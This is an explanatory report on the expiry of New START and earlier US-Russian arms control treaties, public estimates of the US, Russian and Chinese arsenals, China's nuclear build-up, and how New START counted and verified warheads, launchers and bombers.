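# Lapsed nuclear arms treaties and the case for including China in international agreements on dangerous technologies

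## The three largest nuclear arsenals and how treaties limit them

For half a century, nuclear arms control centred on a series of treaties between the United States and Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991), which together hold more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. The two countries' long-range weapons are now without limits for the first time since 1972 (Knox, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, 2026). China, which has the third-largest arsenal, has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state.

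### Warheads, delivery vehicles and deterrence

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to its target. A state can own far more warheads than missiles, since one missile can carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States deploys 400 land-based long-range missiles with one warhead each, although half of them could carry up to three. Its submarine missiles can each carry eight warheads and normally carry four or five, as Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

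Strategic nuclear weapons are long-range weapons carried by intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles or heavy bombers. Shorter-range weapons, called non-strategic or tactical, are meant for use within one region and include bombs for fighter aircraft. Russia has about 1,800 of these and the United States about 200, of which 100 to 120 are at air bases in Europe. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, but the US military classes China's medium- and intermediate-range missiles as non-strategic, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

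SIPRI counts a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, such as a bomber base. Other warheads are in central storage and need some preparation before use. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the stockpile, which is all the warheads the military could use. Retired warheads, which await dismantlement, count towards the total inventory but not the stockpile. Putting stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, which specialists call uploading, enlarges the deployed force without adding new missiles.

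The declared purpose of these weapons is deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to attack by making the consequences too severe. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued that governments misunderstood what deterrence requires. Wohlstetter objected to comparing bombers with bombers and rockets with rockets, because one obsolete aircraft with one old bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. A state could therefore match its rival weapon for weapon and still lose everything in a surprise attack. Deterrence needs a force that can absorb the attack and then strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. US defense secretary Robert McNamara set out the official American version of deterrence, known as assured destruction, in the speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967).

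On this view, the number of warheads a state needs depends on how many would survive an attack. States therefore hide missiles in submarines, move them about on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. Some also prepare to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Kristensen and Korda note that one missile with several warheads could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, along with all the warheads they carry. Such missiles give an advantage to whoever fires first, so a government that fears a first strike has a reason to launch early in a crisis. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees a gain in striking first or in racing to build more weapons.

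### The arsenals in January 2026

The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | Deployed warheads | Stockpile (deployed and stored) | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |

All three states keep more than half of their stockpile in storage, for different reasons. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in reserve, which its planners call a hedge against technical failures or political surprises. China has for decades stored its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is uncertain because it rests partly on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles, and partly on Pentagon reports that some land-based units may mount warheads during exercises.

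The first column shows more than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads New START allowed each side, largely because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were stored at its base. SIPRI counts the weapons themselves, about 300 at American bomber bases and 200 at Russian ones, and adds the American bombs in Europe. This explains all of the American excess but not quite all of the Russian one, since Russia's missiles alone carry an estimated 1,596 warheads. That figure is too close to the limit for an outside estimate to establish that Russia exceeded it, and the US State Department reported in January 2025 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the limit throughout 2024.

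### How analysts arrive at the numbers

The usual public sources on nuclear arsenals are SIPRI's yearbook, the tables of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US research group, and the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on all three. Their team combines official material (budgets, declassified documents, parades, treaty data) with press and think-tank reports and commercial satellite images, checks these sources against each other, and talks privately with officials. Satellite images show silos, submarines and bases, but analysts have to infer how many warheads a missile carries or a bunker holds.

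*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, reports that the team had estimated the US stockpile at 3,708 warheads for September 2023. In 2024 the government declassified the true number, 3,748, so the estimate was about one per cent too low. But the United States publishes more about its nuclear forces than any other nuclear-armed state, so this result does not show that estimates for the others are as accurate.

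Russia's arsenal is harder to estimate. New START required both sides to exchange figures on their deployed strategic forces, from which analysts could estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. Russia's last figures date from September 2022. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads: 2,600 strategic and up to 2,000 shorter-range. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same strategic figure and raises the team's estimate of shorter-range warheads to about 1,794, for a total of 4,400. Most of the rise in SIPRI's figure for Russia, from 4,309 a year earlier, therefore reflects a revised estimate rather than new warheads. The team has little confidence in the shorter-range number because nearly every Russian launcher of that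 class can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers reveals little about the number of warheads. For several years the US government's own estimate ran from 1,000 to 2,000, a range wider than China's entire arsenal.

China has never published the size of its stockpile, and no treaty has obliged it to exchange data on its forces. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads from the forces they could observe unless they assigned up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Their estimate of 620 warheads therefore includes many for missiles that China is still bringing into service. The estimate is reasoned, but it relies on the Pentagon's count and so is not an independent check on it. The team warns more generally that governments and outside experts cite each other until a number looks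 better supported than it is, and that US military assessments tend towards the worst case. It still trusts its Chinese estimate more than those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

### China's build-up since 2020

The Pentagon first published an estimate of China's warheads in 2020, and its figure, in the "low-200s", was lower than outsiders expected. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had counted 290 for the same date, late 2019. In *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report*, FAS wrote that the difference probably came from the word "operational" in the Pentagon's text. FAS had included warheads for missiles and submarines not yet in service, along with some old bomber weapons, and its count without them would have been about 215. The choice of starting point affects how fast the arsenal appears to have grown, since an increase to 620 is nearly a tripling from the low 200s but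 a little more than a doubling from 290.

China's nuclear arsenal grew quickly by both Pentagon and SIPRI estimates. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress gave more than 400 warheads in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. SIPRI's estimate rose by about 100 in a single year, from 500 to 600, according to *China's nuclear arsenal surges 20% in one year, reaching over 600 warheads* (Breaking Defense, 2025). Growth then slowed. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the stockpile had "remained in the low 600s through 2024" and that production had slowed, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025.

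Most of the expansion serves land-based missiles. In 2021 independent researchers using satellite images revealed three new missile silo fields in northern China, with room for up to 320 silos. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them. Korda wrote in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) that the FAS team had not found enough evidence in its images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may rely on other intelligence. Chinese officials call the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but they have not denied that the silo fields exist. By SIPRI's count, China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but far fewer warheads for them.

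The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Starting from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add between 75 and 95 a year, which is four or five times the increase SIPRI estimated for 2025 but less than the increase for 2024. China probably has enough material to do this. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put its military stock in 2023 at about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, which Kristensen and colleagues judge enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. Going much beyond that would require producing more material. Two reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could supply plutonium, although China says they are for civilian use only. The Pentagon's 2022 report also projected about 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure that results from extending the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight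 line, but later reports left it out.

American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it suggested more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon counted in 2020. That year the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, but by its own count this had happened by 2022. Schneider's *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) emphasizes the recent underestimate and argues that official estimates are still too low. The slowdown since 2024 is evidence against assuming they always are. A stockpile of 1,000 warheads by 2030 is plausible, but the actual number could be much higher or lower.

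If China reached 1,000 warheads, its stockpile would still be only about a quarter the size of the American or the Russian one, as SIPRI notes in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In November 2026, the day after Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met and agreed to hold nuclear talks, Trump said that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). To match today's American stockpile in ten years, China would need to add about 300 warheads a year, three times its fastest recent pace. Some US commanders argue that the right measure is how many weapons China has in the field and how quickly it could fire them, not the size of its stockpile. That argument is stronger for missiles than for warheads, because China still keeps nearly all of its warheads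 in storage.

### What a treaty can limit

Some treaties limit the number of weapons, as New START did. Others ban a type of weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. What negotiators choose to limit depends heavily on verification, meaning how each party checks that the others comply. Satellites can find silos and submarine bases but cannot count warheads in a bunker, which is one reason New START did not cap stored warheads.

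A bilateral treaty binds two states, each of which accepts limits in return for the other's. Rivals of similar strength can agree on equal ceilings and inspect each other, but the treaty ends when either leaves and does not bind other states. A multilateral treaty binds many states to common rules and can survive one state's departure. The main nuclear example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five, including China, kept theirs and promised to work towards disarmament. The treaty does not limit how many warheads those five may own.

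People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) study this history because it is the longest record of rival powers limiting a dangerous technology without trusting each other. Nuclear command systems also already use AI for supporting tasks, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*.

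## Which nuclear agreements have ended, and which still hold

Since 1972, Washington and Moscow have signed ten major agreements to limit their nuclear forces, open them to observation or dispose of nuclear material. None of the ten binds both governments today. Three expired, the United States or Russia abandoned four, two never took legal effect and one was replaced by a later agreement. Other agreements still hold, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bans on most kinds of nuclear test and a requirement to give notice of missile launches.

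### How an agreement ends

A treaty binds a state once it enters into force. Before that, governments usually sign the text and then ratify it, giving their final consent after any approval their constitutions require. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. Once the treaty is in force, its own text mostly governs how it can end. Where the text has no rule, customary international law applies, much of it codified in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969).

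A treaty expires when it reaches its end date, while withdrawal means that a party leaves earlier by giving notice. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal when a state decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty both required six months' notice. New START required three.

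Russia suspended New START in 2023, meaning it stopped carrying out the treaty without leaving it. The US State Department called this "legally invalid" because the treaty had no provision for suspension, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). But under the Vienna Convention, a party may suspend a bilateral treaty if the other party commits a serious breach, even if the treaty has no such provision. The United States relied on the same principle in February 2019 when it suspended the INF Treaty, which also had no suspension clause. The better American argument is that Russia's main public reasons, British and French nuclear weapons and Western support for Ukraine, were not American breaches of New START.

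A treaty that never enters into force still has some legal effect, because a state that has signed it should do nothing to defeat its purpose until the state makes clear that it will not become a party. Governments can also make a political pledge to observe limits without any legal duty to do so. In 1977, when the first agreement on long-range weapons (SALT I) was about to expire, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep to it until they had completed its successor, SALT II. They later kept informally to most of SALT II's terms, although neither had ratified it. President Reagan abandoned the American pledge in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded one of the SALT II ceilings by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

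### Ten agreements and their endings

Most of the dates and terms below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Agreement | Signed / in force | Content | Ending and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | 1972 / 1972 | Froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine missiles | Expired in October 1977 at the end of its five-year term |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 / 1972 | Allowed each side two missile-defence sites, and only one from 1974 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 to build wider defences |
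| SALT II | 1979 / never | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, falling to 2,250 | President Carter halted ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| INF Treaty | 1987 / 1988 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile, which Russia denied |
| START I | 1991 / 1994 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles each | Expired in December 2009 at the end of its 15-year term |
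| Open Skies | 1992 / 2002 | Unarmed observation flights over the members' whole territory | The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia in December 2021 |
| START II | 1993 / never | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each, and no land-based missiles with several warheads | Russia renounced it in June 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty |
| Plutonium disposition agreement | 2000 / 2011 | Each side to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium | Russia suspended it in 2016, citing hostile American acts, and withdrew in 2025 |
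| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | 2002 / 2003 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012 | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
| New START | 2010 / 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 delivery vehicles, with 800 launchers and bombers in all | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

START II never entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) says Russia withdrew from it in 2002. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996 and the Russian parliament in 2000, but Russia made its entry into force conditional on American approval of later protocols, some of them about missile defence, and the Senate never approved those protocols. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect,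 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound to refrain from defeating START II's purpose. This ended Russia's limited duty as a signatory, but it was not a withdrawal because the treaty had never been in force.

START I almost failed to take effect. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, leaving strategic weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, when Ukraine followed Belarus and Kazakhstan in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

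The United States and Russia no longer take part in Open Skies, but it still operates among its other 32 members. Its more than 1,500 flights helped countries without good satellites watch their neighbours' forces.

Since 2007, the suspension of an arms control treaty has regularly preceded its end. The longest case is the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear arms. Russia suspended it in December 2007 but said it was not withdrawing. The United States stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011 but kept to the limits. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and the United States and its allies then suspended their own obligations. The INF Treaty, the plutonium agreement and New START also ended without the suspending party returning to full compliance.

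### New START's last five years

New START's original ten-year term ran until 5 February 2021, and the treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration held off on extending it because it wanted a broader agreement that would include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. In October 2020 Putin offered an unconditional one-year extension, which Trump rejected. Russia then accepted an American proposal to combine a one-year extension with a freeze on warheads, but the two governments did not complete the deal. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, as Liang and Kimball of the Arms Control Association recount in *New START on the Brink* (2026). That used up the only extension, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) explains.

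The two sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. Russia stopped exchanging data and attending the treaty's consultative meetings, but promised to stay within the numerical limits for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States responded by withholding its own data and, in June, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

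The numerical limits therefore remained for nearly three years without the treaty's means of checking them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the State Department could not confirm that Russia kept to the warhead limit in 2024. In its next report, the department judged that Russia "likely exceeded" the limit towards the end of 2025, though with no large-scale activity above it. The department called this noncompliance but did not find that it threatened US national security. Russia allowed no inspections that might have tested the US judgement.

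In September 2023 the Biden administration proposed talks on New START compliance, a framework to succeed the treaty, and ways to manage nuclear risks. Russia formally declined in December, and Putin later said it would not hold such talks while the West sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

On 22 September 2025 Putin changed course and said Russia was prepared to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". The offer covered only the numbers and would not have brought back inspections. In October Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", but gave no formal answer. By January he was telling the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires" and that a better agreement would follow, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation.

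American law did not prevent the United States from accepting Putin's proposal. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it insisted that further arms reduction agreements go through the treaty process, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that a president may still make non-binding political commitments without a Senate vote. The ban on a second extension was not an obstacle either, because Putin had proposed parallel restraint outside the treaty.

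On 4 February 2026 the Russian foreign ministry announced that, having received no American reply, it considered neither side bound any longer. New START expired the next day. Trump wrote on social media that "rather than extend" it the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". This was in effect a public refusal, though not a formal reply to Moscow. Asked about a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that any extension would have to be formal, according to AP. On 11 February, however, Russian officials informally promised that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did.

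American officials made no matching promise. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that the expiry ended an era of American "unilateral restraint". According to Kommersant's report on additional warheads for Minuteman III missiles, the US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and to restore nuclear capability to the 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers that it had converted to conventional use. On 10 February Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines.

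If that report is correct, the United States has probably gone over one of the limits Russia offered to keep. It had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each ballistic missile submarine to comply with New START. In September 2022, when both sides last published full figures, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Reopening even one tube would put it over the limit unless it removed a launcher or bomber elsewhere. It had more room on warheads, with 1,420 to Russia's 1,549. The two sides no longer exchange these figures, so neither can confirm that the other is keeping within the limits.

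By July, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was accusing the United States of choosing an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Ryabkov: The US Has Chosen an Arms Race* (2026). On 1 October Putin said Russia was ready to return to talks, but on 20 October Ryabkov said there was still no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings between senior officials at international events. Vedomosti reported that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

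### "Cold War-era" and "first time since 1972"

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, more than 18 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, although commentators often call it a Cold War-era treaty. SALT I, SALT II, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty do date from the Cold War, and START I, signed in July 1991, is a borderline case. The other five agreements in the table came later. New START's limits had only partly fallen behind the technology. The treaty covered a new Russian heavy missile and a glide vehicle that Putin had presented in 2018 as answers to American missile defences, but not Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile or its underwater drone.

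The dates do not support the claim in many reports, including AP's, that the expiry left the two arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. The record since 1972 is below, counting only ceilings on long-range offensive weapons.

| Period | Treaty in force | Political pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October 1972 to October 1977 | SALT I | |
| October 1977 to November 1986 | None | Both sides observed most of the terms of SALT I and then SALT II |
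| November 1986 to December 1994 | None | The United States had abandoned its pledge |
| December 1994 to December 2009 | START I | |
| December 2009 to February 2011 | SORT, with a ceiling that applied only at the end of 2012 | Both sides promised to continue in the spirit of START I |
| February 2011 to February 2026 | New START | |
| Since February 2026 | None | Russia offers to keep the limits if the United States does |

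No treaty capped US and Soviet (later Russian) strategic nuclear weapons for the 17 years between the expiry of SALT I and the entry into force of START I. Even counting political pledges, there was an eight-year gap from November 1986. There would be more gaps under a stricter test that counted only the periods when treaty limits had to be met, because New START gave both sides until February 2018 to meet its limits.

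From 1972 until 2026, at least one treaty in force always limited some American and Russian missiles, bombers or missile defences, but none does now. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, the INF Treaty was in force from 1988 to 2019, and New START, the successor to START I, lasted until 2026.

Negotiators were also usually at work during the earlier gaps, unlike in the present one. Soviet delegates left the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, but negotiations resumed in January 1985. When START I expired in December 2009, the two governments were already negotiating New START, and they signed it four months later. In February 2026 the two governments discussed nuclear arms control briefly during talks in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine, but they have started no formal negotiations since.

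### What remains in force

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. Now that New START has expired, this is the main legal obligation on the United States and Russia concerning the size of their arsenals, and it applies equally to China. But the article sets no deadline, and many states without nuclear weapons complain that it has produced little disarmament.

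Three older treaties restrict nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, though China never joined it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, forbids underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 limits the yield of other underground nuclear explosions.

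The Outer Space Treaty, which has 116 parties, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the moon. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was planning a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon. Russia could develop such a satellite without breaking the treaty, as long as it did not place a nuclear weapon in orbit. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that urged states to respect the ban and not to develop nuclear weapons for placement in orbit.

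Several risk reduction measures also remain. The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major strategic exercises. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and the United States promised notices under both. Neither agreement depended on New START, so its expiry did not end them. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021. The United States and China have no standing agreement on launch notices, but China warned Washington before a long-range missile test in September 2024, and the United States gave similar notice once in return.

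The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) still have a forum called the P5 process. It has produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms and, in January 2022, a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Ryabkov suggested in October 2026 that France, as the next chair, might hold new consultations there. The P5 process can bring the Chinese, American and Russian governments together, but it imposes no limits on any of them.

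The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not yet taken effect. It would ban all nuclear explosions, however small, and 187 states had signed it by May 2025. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 but remains a signatory, which puts it in the same legal position as the United States and China.

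Most restraint on nuclear testing depends on national pledges, and the United States has kept to its moratorium on nuclear explosions since 1992. In October 2025 Trump announced that testing would resume, but the US energy secretary said the next month that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of carrying out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. The test-ban organisation's monitoring network, which has about 90 per cent of its planned 337 stations and laboratories running, detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear test, but experts say it can miss very small explosions inside underground metal chambers. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the test-ban treaty enters into force.

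## What New START counted and how it was checked

New START set three limits for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. Each side could choose its own mix of forces within these limits. START I had restricted that mix more, with separate limits for warheads on heavy land-based missiles and on mobile ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

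### Why there was a third limit

The outline that Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed in July 2009 set limits only on warheads and delivery vehicles. The negotiators added the ceiling of 800 to hinder "break-out", a rapid expansion of the deployed force beyond the treaty's limits. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* (2010), written for the Senate, is the source for this account and for most of the procedures described below.

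A missile counted as deployed only while it was in its launcher. Limits on deployed weapons alone would have let a state keep hundreds of empty silos and fill them in a crisis. Under the third limit, a state with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep at most 100 empty launchers and non-deployed bombers. The treaty did not cap spare missiles, which add little to a force without launchers to fire them. Both sides had to keep spares at listed sites and agreed not to build systems for reloading launchers quickly.

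American planners used the whole allowance. The force that the Pentagon announced in 2014 had 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers deployed, which met the ceiling of 700. The remaining 100 places under the ceiling of 800 went to 50 empty silos, four test launchers, 40 tubes on submarines in overhaul and six bombers. Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers for March 2022, and 761 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. That put it well below the ceiling of 700 but at about 95 per cent of the ceiling of 800. Its 1,474 declared warheads were also about 95 per cent of the number allowed.

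### How the treaty counted warheads

For missiles, New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted. A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and those with conventional warheads counted too. START I instead assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that type had carried in tests, and multiplied that by the number of launchers. SORT, the 2002 treaty, had no common rule, so each government decided for itself which warheads counted as deployed.

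Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although the maximum load is 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so counting mounted weapons would have given zero. The negotiators settled on one as a compromise. The State Department defended the low figure, arguing that bombers are too slow to be useful in a surprise first strike.

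To see how the rules worked, suppose a state has 300 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and 30 empty silos. It has 12 submarines with 20 tubes each. Two are in overhaul with empty tubes, and the missiles on the other ten carry four warheads each but could carry eight. The state also has 55 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons, and five of them are in repair.

| | Number | Towards 1,550 | Towards 700 | Towards 800 |
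|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles in silos | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Empty silos | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Submarine missiles in tubes, four warheads each | 200 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Empty tubes on submarines in overhaul | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Bombers at their bases | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bombers in repair | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Bomber weapons in bunkers at the bases | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare missile warheads in storage | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
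| **Total** | | **1,150** | **550** | **625** |

This state owns 2,900 usable warheads and declares 1,150. It could legally take 400 warheads out of storage and add two to each submarine missile, which would bring its declared total to the limit of 1,550. Adding another two to each missile would put it 400 over. Loading all 800 weapons onto the bombers would not change the declared total.

Under START I, the same force would have counted as at least 2,400 warheads if the submarine missile had been flight-tested with eight warheads and the bombers carried long-range cruise missiles. The treaty counted ten warheads for each American bomber with such missiles. Under SORT, the United States would have counted 1,900 because it included weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia would have counted 1,100 because it left out bomber weapons entirely.

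The bomber rule left out fewer weapons than the maximum load suggests. Fully loaded, the 60 American bombers could carry 960 to 1,200 weapons, but SIPRI estimates that only about 300 are kept at bomber bases. Stored missile warheads were the larger omission. The treaty neither limited nor tracked a warhead once it was removed from its missile, so a state that keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, as China does, would have a very low count.

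Some critics argued that the treaty's limits would not cover a missile launched from a railway wagon. The treaty described a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device", and they pointed out that a locomotive pulls the wagon. The Congressional Research Service thought such a launcher would count, because the treaty's general definition covered any device for launching an intercontinental missile. Russia had retired its last rail-based missiles before the treaty, so the two governments never had to settle the question.

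### Data, notices and satellites

Each side first checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. New START forbade either side to jam or blind the other's satellites, or to use concealment that would obstruct verification, but it allowed ordinary shelters at missile bases.

Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, the two governments exchanged databases listing the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, along with the number of warheads on the missiles at each base. They replaced the whole database every six months. The public saw only the totals for the three limits, and even these changed for routine reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) points out that Russia's declared warheads fell by 100 in the six months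 to March 2020 because launchers were undergoing maintenance and upgrades, with no real reduction in the force.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner could not change. For its bombers, the United States planned to use the tail numbers. If a missile was inside a canister or silo, the owner had to repeat the number on the canister or near the launcher so that inspectors could read it. Inspectors who found a missile at a site not listed for it in the database would have had evidence of a violation. A country hiding an extra missile would therefore have had to keep it away from every site open to inspection.

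The two countries kept the database current between updates by notifying each other of changes through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in their capitals that exchange official messages. They had to report most changes, such as a missile leaving its silo for maintenance, within five days. They also had to report when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours away from its base.

Each country had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, and had to include the missile's serial number. This mattered most for Russia's mobile missiles, which come from a plant at Votkinsk. The notice gave the United States time to use satellites to watch a missile leave, and Russia had to give another notice when the missile reached its destination. START I had also allowed permanent monitoring at the plant. By 2010 American officials were less worried about secret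 stockpiles, because Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens a year.

The five-day rule had one important exception, the number of warheads on a missile. A state could add or remove warheads without telling the other side until the next six-monthly update. Between updates, the only newer figures came from the briefing at the start of an inspection.

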